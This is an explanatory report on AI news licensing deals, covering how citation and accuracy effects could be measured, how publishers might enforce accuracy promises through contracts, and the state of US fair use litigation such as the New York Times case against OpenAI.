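The experiment provides limited evidence about licensing. It covered all kinds of websites, not just news, and excluded phones. It also removed the whole overview, so it can't show whether sites cited in the overview lose fewer visits than sites that aren't. The loss was greatest for the top three search results, though, so a high rank didn't protect publishers.

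A citation can benefit a publisher even when nobody clicks, by reminding readers that the publisher exists. It also benefits the developer, because the news brands cited in an AI answer contribute to its credibility, according to a survey reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026). In another survey, reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, so most see the newspaper's name without checking what it reported.

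Accuracy becomes more important as citations increase. If an assistant gets a fifth of its answers wrong and a licensed publisher's citations rise from 690 to 1,020 a month, the number of wrong answers carrying the publisher's name rises from 138 to 204. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

### A study that could settle it

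Following the same publishers before and after they sign is the most practical way to measure a deal's effect. Researchers would ask several assistants a fixed list of news questions every day, starting months before any deal. They would also track similar publishers that never sign.

Suppose ChatGPT cites the Courier in 10 of 100 answers before the newspaper's deal with OpenAI and in 18 afterwards. Over the same period, ChatGPT's citations of a similar newspaper without a deal rise from 10 to 13. The Courier gained eight citations and the other paper three, so the estimated effect of the deal is five citations per 100 answers. It would support the estimate if the Courier's citations on Perplexity also rose by only three, because a sudden rise in the Courier's reputation should have increased its citations on both services.

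The comparison group is essential because the products keep changing. OtterlyAI and PressRanger note that ChatGPT changed its citation behaviour on August 8, 2026. A publisher that signed a deal that week could have seen its citations rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the deal.

Comparing the Courier with the other newspaper could overstate the Courier's gain in citations. An answer has room for only a few sources, so if ChatGPT starts citing the Courier more, it may cite the other newspaper less, which would widen the gap between them. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing comparison papers from other towns, which don't compete with the Courier for citations in the same answers.

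Researchers would also need to know when the developer began using the feed, which may be months after the announcement, and when the publisher unblocked the crawler. If a publisher unblocked the crawler some weeks before its feed began, researchers could separate the effect of access from the effect of the rest of the deal.

Since November 2026, OpenAI's Business Hub has shown verified businesses how often ChatGPT mentions them and how many clicks they receive, according to *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026). The article gives an example of 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days, or about 3.5 clicks per 100 mentions. The hub doesn't show users' questions, so a local publisher whose mentions doubled after a licensing deal couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had started to favour it or people had asked more about its town.

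Counting citations would show only how often publishers are cited. To measure accuracy, journalists would have to compare a sample of the answers with the articles they cite, without knowing which publishers had deals, and record whether each answer reported its source faithfully and reflected any correction.

A publisher and a developer could run a stronger test. The Courier could send a randomly chosen half of its new articles through the licensed feed and leave the other half for the developer's crawler to find on the Courier's website. Both halves would have the same pool of authors, audience and reputation, so any consistent difference in how often or how accurately the assistant cited them would come from the feed. The test would show whether sending a correction directly to the developer gets it into answers sooner, but it wouldn't detect a preference for the Courier as a whole.

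## Who could enforce a promise about accuracy, and how?

Normally only the two companies that sign a licence can enforce it, so a promise about accuracy is enforced only if the publisher notices a breach and wants to act. Suppose the Eastport Courier has a licence worth $60,000 a year with a correction duty like the specimen above, and on Friday the developer's assistant still wrongly names Hillside School. The Courier would have to find the wrong answer, show that the clause covers it, prove a loss and obtain a remedy worth having.

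### Finding the wrong answer

The Media Copilot observes that the AI platform keeps the interface, the data and the relationship with the person asking. The Courier may therefore hear about the error only if a parent complains, and the developer can then dispute whether one screenshot is genuine or typical.

An editor can ask the assistant the question, but its answers vary. If it names Hillside in 10% of them, the editor needs to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The editor also has to ask questions that readers might ask. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) reports that when the New York Times sued over ChatGPT's copying of its articles, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to make "tens of thousands of attempts" with "deceptive prompts". A developer accused of inaccuracy could make the same argument.

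A publisher can test what an AI assistant says, but only the developer's logs show what the assistant told readers and how many of them it told. In October 2025, lawyers for the Chicago Tribune's owner asked Perplexity to confirm that it was not using the group's articles. Perplexity's lawyers replied that the company did not obtain or rely on the articles' full text. The Tribune sued, alleging that Perplexity's answers contained verbatim copies. The Tribune had no licence, but a licensee with no right to see the logs would also have to rely on its own tests and the developer's statements.

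A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records, though slowly. In September 2026 a court unsealed Microsoft's own measurements, which showed that click-through rates for the Times and the Daily News were 83–93% lower in Copilot than in Bing search (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*). The Times had filed its case almost three years earlier, and that is too long to wait for a correction about school water.

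### Audit rights and usage reports

A publisher can negotiate for usage reports and audit rights in the contract. In a usage report, the developer regularly states how often it retrieved, displayed or linked to the publisher's articles. An audit right lets the publisher, or an accountant it appoints, inspect the records behind that report. Royalty contracts commonly allow one audit a year, which the licensor pays for unless the auditor finds a large underpayment.

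An auditor of that kind checks a count, such as whether the assistant retrieved the Courier's articles 40,000 times or 55,000. To check accuracy, the auditor would need the text of the answers and the version of the article behind each one, and the developer may have kept neither. The developer would also have to remove personal details from the answers, because people tell assistants about their health and their children. A contract could meet both needs by requiring the developer to keep a random, anonymised sample of the answers that cite the publisher.

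According to Rob Kelly's review of 44 deals, *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, some publishers track usage of their content through reports, and some with large deals require live dashboards. Others have asked for logs of the questions that triggered their content, partly to enforce attribution. Kelly doesn't mention audit rights, agreed damages, liability caps or arbitration, though the contracts may well contain them.

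How a publisher is paid probably affects how much it knows about the use of its articles. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, told staff that the company's usage-based deal with Amazon gave it more control and "more visibility". A developer has to count use to calculate a usage-based payment, but not a flat fee. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) quotes Jon Roberts describing People Inc.'s contract with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Publishers on flat fees, whose income is the safest, may therefore know the least about how their articles are used, unless they negotiated separately for reports.

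Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that publishers in one-to-one deals are "negotiating blind", and that licensing start-ups have built a business on supplying the information publishers lack. The start-ups' tools track crawler activity and content use, according to Digital Content Next.

### Could software supply the evidence?

*Aegon* proposes a shared ledger of access records that nobody could quietly rewrite. It would work like this:

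1. The developer obtains a signed digital licence from a broker before fetching an article.
2. The publisher's server checks the signature and delivers the text. The publisher then records a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word.
3. The developer's software sends a signed record each time it fetches, splits, indexes, retrieves or cites the article.
4. The broker combines the codes for all the ledger's entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code represents the whole ledger. The broker signs and publishes that code.

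Changing an old entry would change the final code. An auditor could confirm that one transaction is in a ledger of a million by checking about 20 codes, without reading the other entries.

Each later record refers back to the original fetch, which could help the Courier distinguish between causes of an error that outside testers can't easily tell apart. If the assistant answered on Friday from a passage it fetched on Monday, the log could show that the developer had missed its deadline for replacing the old copy. If the log showed the corrected passage, the error more likely came from the model or another source.

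According to the paper, a developer can leave events out of the log or copy the text into a separate system, and both sides have to trust the broker. Penalties for cheating would still depend on a contract. The paper gives performance targets but no measured results.

Corrections to news stories would cause a further problem. The broker would fetch 5% of articles again to check that publishers had delivered what they claimed. The paper treats news articles as stable enough for this, but if the Courier corrected its story between the two fetches, the fingerprints would differ even though nobody had cheated. The log also doesn't record whether an answer reported its source faithfully. The Courier would still need to check that by testing the answers, which it can do without the developer's cooperation.

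### Does the clause cover the answer?

The specimen clause makes this step easy because it names the claim, the deadline and the test. The known wording of real deals makes it harder. Le Monde said that Perplexity would insert a link each time it used one of the newspaper's articles to form an answer. A missing link would break that promise, but Le Monde would have to show that Perplexity had used the article. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the French newspaper Le Figaro's articles would be "discoverable using summaries and excerpts", with links, but a summary that got the story wrong would still make the article discoverable.

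A promise of "reasonable efforts" binds a developer more than a stated aim does, but it still covers the developer's conduct rather than its results. The developer could argue that its rivals also refresh their copies once a day and that doing it hourly would cost too much. The Courier would need an expert to show that a sensible company would have done better.

The stronger phrase "best efforts" also leaves room for argument. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had promised to use its best efforts to maintain sales of Ballantine beer. A US appeals court held that the brewer did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy, but that it had broken its promise by pursuing profit without fairly considering Ballantine's sales. The parties needed a trial and an appeal to settle this, whereas checking compliance with a four-hour deadline requires only measuring the time elapsed.

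If the contract has no accuracy clause at all, a court is unlikely to add one that two well-advised companies left out.

### Proving a loss, or agreeing on one

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the publisher where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. To recover them, the Courier must show with reasonable certainty that the error cost it money. A parent who trusts the paper less may cancel months later or not at all, and may not give a reason.

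In *Bloor*, the court estimated Ballantine's lost sales from the sales of two similar beers. The Courier could likewise compare its cancellations with those of a similar newspaper, but the effect of one error would probably be too small to distinguish from normal changes in subscriptions. A publisher that proves a breach but no loss usually receives a token sum.

The parties can avoid having to prove the publisher's loss by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum for each failure, which lawyers call liquidated damages. In an invented example, the assistant fails the Hillside test on Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and 400 people receive the wrong answer. Six of them cancel subscriptions worth $120 a year, but only two mention the answer. An editor also spends five hours on complaints, at $40 an hour. The Courier can prove a loss of $440, with $240 from the two subscriptions and $200 from the editor's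 time. If the contract instead set liquidated damages at $2,000 for each day on which a corrected claim fails the test, the developer would owe $6,000.

| | Damages the Courier must prove | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The breach, the loss and a link between them | A failed test |
| Hillside error | $440 | $6,000 |
| Ten similar errors in a year | $4,400 | $60,000 |
| Ten errors as a share of the licence fee | 7% | 100% |

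If a system for processing the Courier's corrections would cost the developer $15,000 a year, the developer would save money by ignoring the corrections under the first contract and by building the system under the second. In practice the contracts differ even more, because nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $440.

A charge of $15 for each wrong answer would produce the same $6,000, but the Courier would need the developer's logs to count the wrong answers, while a daily charge requires only the test.

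US courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it was a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not if it serves only to punish. Harm to a reputation is hard to calculate, which helps the Courier. It could probably defend $2,000 a day, but not $1 million.

English courts ask whether the sum a contract sets for a breach is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss.

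A fixed sum per item adds up quickly when the publisher is large. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun is claiming ¥16,500 from Perplexity for each of 119,467 articles, or about £9.9 million in all, according to Press Gazette. The claim is for alleged copying and isn't based on a contract, but it shows why a developer would resist a fixed sum per error or insist on a yearly maximum.

Technology contracts often cap each side's liability, commonly at the previous year's fees, and exclude some kinds of loss. A $60,000 cap wouldn't affect a $440 claim. An exclusion for lost reputation would hurt the Courier more, because it would rule out compensation for most of the harm. Neither an agreed sum for errors nor a liability cap appears in any published account of an AI news deal, so nobody outside the companies knows how common these terms are.

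### Stopping the error

The Courier may care less about compensation than about getting the answer fixed. Courts usually order a company to keep a promise only when money would be an inadequate remedy, such as when the harm is to a reputation. They also prefer orders that let them tell whether the company has complied. A judge could order the developer to delete Monday's version of the article, but would probably hesitate to order it to make its assistant accurate.

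A publisher can terminate without a judge's approval, but only for a serious breach, and one wrong answer might not qualify. Many contracts also give the other side time to fix a breach. If the Courier's contract allowed 15 days, as AFP's does with Télé Liban, the developer could leave Hillside in its answers for two weeks without losing the licence. A clause that counts repeated failures would close this gap. But if the Courier terminated, it would lose its fee, and the model would keep whatever it had learned in training. A milder sanction, if the contract allows it, would be to suspend the live feed until the developer fixes the error.

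Many commercial contracts send disputes to **arbitration**, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, and the parties can pick someone who understands retrieval systems. The decision is hard to appeal and usually stays confidential. If an arbitrator ruled that "reasonable efforts" required hourly updates, other publishers with the same clause and readers who had received the wrong answers might never find out.

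### Why readers can't sue

The parent in Eastport is harmed most directly by Friday's answer but isn't a party to the Courier's licence, so normally can't sue to enforce it. The main exception is for intended third-party beneficiaries, people to whom the parties meant to give an enforceable benefit. The standard example is the named beneficiary of a life insurance policy. Someone who merely stands to gain if the parties keep their promises is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue.

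A New York case from 1928, *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, shows how narrow the exception is. A company that had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants allegedly failed to provide enough water during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The warehouse's owner sued on the city's contract and lost, because the contract did not show that the company had agreed to be liable to individual members of the public. If people whose buildings depend on the hydrants are only incidental beneficiaries, people who ask an AI assistant about the news probably are too.

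English law makes it slightly easier for outsiders to enforce a contract. Under a 1999 statute, they can enforce a term that purports to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name or description, unless the parties intended otherwise. But English and American commercial contracts routinely include a sentence ruling out such claims.

Hillside's head teacher, whom parents may blame for a problem the school never had, faces the same obstacle. A person misdescribed in an answer may have a claim under defamation or data protection law, but not under the licence. A radio station without a licensing deal can't enforce the Courier's contract either, even if the assistant credits the Courier with the station's reporting.

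A publisher and a developer could give outsiders the right to enforce their agreement. For example, the contract might let anyone named in a corrected article demand that the developer's assistant stop repeating the old claim. But neither side has much reason to propose this, because the developer would face an unpredictable number of complaints and the publisher would gain little.

Outsiders must therefore rely on the publisher, which is free to put its own interests first. The Courier could drop its complaint about Hillside in exchange for a higher fee or a larger logo. Simon warns that what suits the parties to these deals may not benefit society, and such a settlement would be an example.

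### No known lawsuit over a broken news licence

Press Gazette lists 23 legal actions by publishers and other content owners against AI companies between January 2023 and May 2026. No publisher in these cases accuses an AI company of breaking a signed licence. Most of the cases concern copyright, and some add trademark or competition claims. The closest claims are about terms that websites set for all visitors, which the AI companies never negotiated. Reddit, a discussion site, accuses Anthropic of breaching its user agreement. Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, and a group of Canadian news organisations accuse OpenAI of breaching their terms of use. There appear to be no publicly known disputes over a broken AI news licence outside this list.

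Developers may be keeping their promises. But few of these contracts seem to include a promise about accuracy, and a publisher can't sue over a duty that isn't in its contract. Publishers may also have missed breaches, settled them by phone or taken them to confidential arbitration. The contracts are also new, and the first dates from July 2023.

Publishers that license their work to one AI company have sued others that weren't paying them. News Corp sued Perplexity five months after signing with OpenAI, and The Atlantic and Vox Media sued Cohere while they held OpenAI licences. This fits the idea that a fee discourages complaints, although a company without a licence is also the more obvious target for a copyright claim. Without lawsuits over these clauses, there is no public judgment showing how a court would read them.

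### When can a publisher threaten not to renew?

A publisher can punish a careless developer by letting their contract expire, which requires no lawsuit. Henry Blodget, the founder of Business Insider, pointed out in 2024 that News Corp could cancel its OpenAI deal after five years if it went badly, but he added that "OpenAI will be fine with or without News Corp" (Marshall, *Key questions around OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers*). If he was right about that, the threat to leave would put little pressure on OpenAI.

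It matters more when the developer needs a continuing supply that it can't get elsewhere. AP is in a strong position because few organisations could replace its live vote counts, and its first contract with OpenAI lasted only two years. A national newspaper is easier to replace if its rivals cover the same events. The Courier may be the only paper reporting on Eastport's water, but a developer will lose few customers over bad answers about one town.

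Developers can also refuse to renew. Facebook chose not to renew the licences for its News tab after moving staff and money away from news in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*. A publisher that relies on the fee may therefore worry more about renewal than the developer does.

The British magazine publisher Future renewed its 2024 partnership with OpenAI in December 2026. At the time, it was cutting jobs and had just posted an annual loss of £202.2 million (Kerr, 2026, *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*). The renewal gives the whole company access to ChatGPT Enterprise. Future evidently preferred this deal to no deal, but its choice is weak evidence that ChatGPT had reported Future's articles accurately.

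The developer also has to lose something when a publisher leaves. In 2024 Louis Dreyfus, Le Monde's chief executive, said that without an agreement AI companies would use the newspaper's work anyway and give it nothing in return. Publishers have since become better at blocking crawlers, but an assistant can still use other outlets' versions of a story. If the Courier left, Friday's answer might come from a regional paper's uncorrected rewrite, and the Courier would have no contract under which to complain.

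Non-renewal is also slow, and it ends the whole deal. News Corp signed its five-year contract in May 2024, so if ChatGPT misreported one of its stories that summer, the company could not decline to renew until 2029. It would then have to weigh the error against losing the fee, the software and the links. In the invented example, the Courier would have to give up $60,000 a year to punish errors with a provable cost of $4,400.

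Competition between developers improves those odds, because a publisher with several buyers can drop one and keep most of its income. Meta's expansion may help. Its assistant Muse reached the UK in November 2026, and Davies notes that each new country brings users who ask about local news. Meta has so far responded by paying publishers, including Le Monde and News Corp's British papers. A publisher with several buyers could make better handling of corrections a condition of signing again.

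## How far do the deals depend on unsettled copyright law?

US courts have not settled whether a developer needs permission to train a model on news articles, so nobody knows what that permission is worth. Deals for live feeds and paywalled archives depend less on the answer, because a developer can't get those without the publisher's help. Copyright law affects terms about accuracy only indirectly, through the publisher's bargaining power.

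That power comes from what would happen without a deal, which lawyers call bargaining in the shadow of the law. Suppose that for each year a developer uses the Eastport Courier's articles without a licence, it faces a 25% chance of owing the paper $200,000. That risk costs it an average of $50,000 a year. If it also values a direct feed at $30,000 a year, a licence is worth up to $80,000 a year to it, enough to cover a $60,000 fee and the $15,000 system for processing corrections.

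If a court ruling cut the chance to 5%, the risk would cost $10,000 and the licence would be worth at most $40,000. The Courier could still insist on the correction system, but only if it accepted a fee of $25,000 or less. A newspaper short of money might well give up the system to get a higher fee.

The Courier couldn't afford to fight such a case itself, but it would benefit if the New York Times won one. The New York Times says in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that it negotiated with OpenAI and Microsoft for months before it sued, seeking "fair value for the use of its content". OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it was negotiating in good faith and learned of the lawsuit by reading the Times.

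### The four fair use factors

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. The table roughly assesses each factor for news, and separates training from retrieval because courts judge each use separately.

| Factor | Training use | Retrieval use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Favours developers: a model learns patterns of language, while an article informs readers | Closer: the answer also informs a reader about the news |
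| Nature of the work | Favours developers: news is published and mostly factual | Favours developers for the same reason |
| Amount copied | Whole articles, but users see almost none of the text | Snippets or pages, parts of which may reach the user |
| Effect on the market | Disputed: lost licence fees and a flood of cheap articles | Harder for developers: an answer can replace a visit |

The first factor favours copying that is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. Google scanned millions of whole books to make them searchable and showed users short snippets. In the Google Books case (2015), the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, held that this was fair use.

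The Supreme Court later made the test stricter. In 2023 it ruled against licensing Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, because Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph that the photographer also licensed to magazines. Jason Kint, who runs a publishers' trade body, reports that the news publishers begin their argument with this case (Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*).

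Trial judges have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two California judges held that training on books was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Four months earlier, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross, a company that copied summaries of court decisions to build a legal search tool. He found that the copying wasn't transformative and would hurt Westlaw, the service that owned the summaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom*. The ruling is an imperfect guide to cases about ChatGPT, because Ross competed directly with Westlaw and Ross's tool didn't generate text.

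### The motions of September 2026

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news plaintiffs each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. The plaintiffs (the Times, the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept) are suing over more than 10.8 million articles. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' own experts found that only 6.3 million were used in training.

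The publishers also want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages for all of them would be about $4.5 billion. If each issue counted as one work instead, the total would be about $27 million, since a daily newspaper prints roughly 35,000 issues in that time. The choice between articles and issues could therefore affect what a developer will pay for a licence almost as much as fair use does.

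OpenAI's best evidence concerns "regurgitation", or verbatim copying. The company reports in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates.

Deliberate attempts to extract articles also had limited success. OpenAI's expert chose one article from each of 19 outlets, tried more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying, and obtained an average of 2.3% of the text. Experts for three of the publishers used over 250 million prompts and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, averaging under 4.4% of each. Google won the Google Books case even though experts had extracted 16% of a book.

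A low rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, the rate its expert found would mean about 1,200 copied passages a week, though most would probably be short. Paraphrases don't count as regurgitation, and neither would the answer that wrongly named Hillside School, so the figures don't measure how often ChatGPT gave users the substance of an article or whether it got the article right.

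### Traffic and substitution

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to study whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT. He found no effect. OpenAI also says that the publishers' experts criticised his work without offering their own empirical analysis, and that the Times has more subscribers and revenue than ever.

Growing revenue is weak evidence that ChatGPT did no harm, because the Times might have grown faster without it. Goldfarb's study is stronger evidence because it followed individual users. But it studied ChatGPT, while Microsoft's unsealed measurements showed far lower click-through rates in Copilot than in Bing. Both results could be right if people rarely click on links in Copilot but still visit the Times through its app, or if too few people use Copilot for the loss to affect total traffic.

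Redactions hide much of the publishers' other evidence. One unredacted statistic in their brief comes from Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that in June 2025 OpenAI crawled 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. These ratios show an unequal exchange, but not that publishers lost visitors. According to OpenAI, the publishers also withdrew one study after the court granted a motion in which OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded it.

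Because the evidence is so incomplete, this point could depend on who bears the burden of proof. Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to establish it. The publishers argue that this includes proving that the copying did not harm their existing or potential markets.

The news publishers suing Microsoft and OpenAI argue mainly that chatbots substitute for newspapers, because a reader who gets an answer from a chatbot has no need to visit the newspaper. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026).

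OpenAI replies that "nobody owns facts". The Times can't stop ChatGPT from reporting that the New York Philharmonic has a new music director, even if the newspaper spent money finding out. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit accepted that an author might lose a sale because a snippet supplied a historical fact, but held that copyright generally doesn't protect against that loss. Judge Stein ruled in April 2025 that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

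The publishers can accept that copyright doesn't protect facts and still object to how the developers obtained them. They challenge the copying at several stages, including collecting, training on and retrieving articles, and argue that each stage needs its own justification. OpenAI points to cases that allowed copying to extract unprotected material, such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. Accolade's games didn't contain Sega's protected code, and the court still allowed the copying even though they competed with Sega's own games, which helps OpenAI. The publishers can respond that Accolade wrote new games, whereas a chatbot's answer may offer little beyond what the article reported.

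### Could cheap AI articles count as harm?

The publishers also rely on a theory called market dilution. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that training might be unlawful if models flood the market with competing works, even when no single work copies the original. But he ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented almost no evidence of this. The news publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than one cent each. They cite the example of Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees.

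The US Department of Justice (2026) rejects this theory in a statement supporting OpenAI. It points out that the writer Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. The department argues that, by the judge's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published something that competed with his books. The difference in scale weakens this comparison, since Didion could not have written a million articles for $6,800. But the department also argues, more basically, that copyright protects a work against copying, not against competition from different works in the same genre.

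### Does an unblocked crawler have permission?

OpenAI has an additional defence for retrieval. ChatGPT first gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing, then selects which pages to request. OpenAI says that more than 96% of the browsing copies in dispute were only Bing results, for which it never requested the articles themselves.

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. OpenAI announced the name of its browsing crawler in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the crawler. OpenAI argues that it had an implied licence during that time because it could infer consent. It cites *Field v. Google* (2006), in which an author knew how to stop Google from storing copies of his pages and chose not to.

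A New York judge rejected a similar defence in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a case about a company that sent clients excerpts of news stories. OpenAI replies that the judge wrongly assumed robots.txt must block all crawlers or none, when a publisher can block OpenAI's browsing crawler and still admit others. That difference is real, but publishers let search engines copy their pages largely because search engines send them readers. It is therefore doubtful that their silence also permitted copying for a product that may keep readers away.

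The defence would cover only copies made before a publisher blocked the crawler. It would still matter to small newspapers that missed the announcement, because an implied licence comes with no fee and no promise of attribution or correction. According to Sookman, Judge Stein held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring a robots.txt block doesn't breach the US ban on circumventing technical protections. The crawling could still infringe copyright.

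### The government's position, and the wait for a ruling

The Justice Department filed its statement on September 1, 2026. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the filing appears to be the first time the federal government has taken a position in the AI training cases. In the statement, which is only advisory, the department calls training "extraordinarily transformative". It takes no general position on outputs, but accepts that an output that reconstructs and distributes an original work may not be transformative.

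The department also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford training licences, and that the fees would mostly benefit established media with large archives. In a footnote, it adds that publishers can sell access to real-time and paywalled articles however the court rules on training (copy provided by The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). If so, a defeat for the Times would hurt publishers that sell old, freely available articles for training much more than those that sell a live feed. Most recent deals already include live access or attribution, so the market is less exposed to a ruling on training than it was in 2024.

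Courts could treat retrieval differently from training. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If a court agreed, AI companies would have much less reason to buy training licences and more reason to buy display licences.

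Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use by November 2. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported in September that he was expected to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The rulings may come in stages, because the publishers' motion covers retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft while a dispute over sanctions against OpenAI is resolved first.

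### Do existing deals prove that unlicensed copying does harm?

Publishers can use the licensing market that Gibson describes as evidence against developers that don't pay. The argument has four steps:

1. The fourth factor covers harm to the market for licensing a work, as well as to its sales.
2. Developers already pay to train on news, so a licensing market exists.
3. A developer that trains without paying deprives a publisher of a fee in that market.
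4. Unlicensed training therefore harms the market for the work, which counts against fair use.

Critics say the third step is circular. The Courier has lost a fee only if the developer owed it one, and the developer owed one only if the training was not fair use, which is the question before the court. If unpaid fees counted as harm, a reviewer who quoted a novel would harm its author by not buying a licence. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both refused to count lost training fees for similar reasons.

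The publishers' best reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit counted the lost licence fees because journal publishers had already set up a workable way to sell photocopying permission. It limited this reasoning to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This avoids much of the circularity, because a judge can check whether buyers and sellers are already trading. Judge Bibas likewise recognised an "AI training data market" in the Ross case, according to MLRC's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment Against Fair Use Defense in AI Context* (2025).

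Developers have a good answer in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The posters' copyright owner had sold others licences for similar uses, but the Second Circuit held that an owner can't claim the market for a transformative use just by selling licences for it. Developers can also argue that the deals are poor evidence of a training market, because the fee often covers a live feed, display rights and protection from lawsuits as well.

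The two precedents are compatible because Texaco's scientists used the articles much as other readers did, while the book used the posters for a new purpose. The number of deals therefore can't settle the dispute. The deals will probably carry little weight if Judge Stein finds that training is transformative, but they will be strong evidence of harm if he finds that it isn't.

The publishers' argument is stronger for retrieval, because news agencies sold live feeds long before chatbots existed. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit found that a service that let clients search television broadcasts and watch short clips was somewhat transformative but not fair use. Clients' willingness to pay for the service showed that there was a market for it, and Fox was losing revenue from that market. An assistant that displays extracts of articles is similar to TVEyes, though one that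 reports only the facts is less so.

Kint argues for payment on policy grounds that don't depend on these precedents. Every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each has a reason to take it for free and hope the others pay. This is a good argument for making all developers contribute, but Congress could require this without deciding that training infringes copyright.

### Why a publisher victory would not require accurate answers

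A judge who ruled for the publishers could award damages and order developers to stop copying without permission. But the ruling wouldn't give publishers a right to accurate summaries, because an inaccurate summary copies no more than an accurate one.

If publishers won on copyright, they could more easily demand an accuracy clause, because they could refuse permission without one. But they could use the same power to demand more money. Some AI answers might even get worse, if developers used free, uncorrected rewrites of the Courier's article to avoid paying for the original.

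The publishers also make a separate claim that is closer to attribution. US law forbids anyone from intentionally removing **copyright management information**, such as a title, byline or copyright notice, if they have reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. The publishers accuse OpenAI of stripping this information from articles before training. They argue that a model trained on the notices along with the text might reproduce both, so users would know whose work they were reading.

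OpenAI replies that raw web pages are full of code, and that its software was designed to keep readable text rather than remove names. It also argues that if training is fair use, there was no infringement to conceal. Its expert examined 68 alleged regurgitations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63. One reason is that the publishers' experts often put parts of the article into their prompts.

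If the publishers won this claim, developers might keep bylines and notices in their training data, but that wouldn't ensure that an assistant named the right newspaper. A model trained on thousands of articles with the Courier's byline could still attribute something to the paper that it never published, and OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test their theory. Keeping the byline wouldn't help with corrections either, since Monday's story and Wednesday's corrected version could carry the same byline.

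### Two settlements

Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in 2025, demanding payment and an end to the unauthorised collection of its articles. Under the deal that ended the lawsuit, the newspaper supplies real-time news to ChatGPT, according to LatAm Journalism Review. The deal may include duties that the companies haven't disclosed, but its announced terms on attribution are weaker than those several publishers obtained without suing. Folha may have preferred money to firmer terms. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling that other Brazilian publishers could use.

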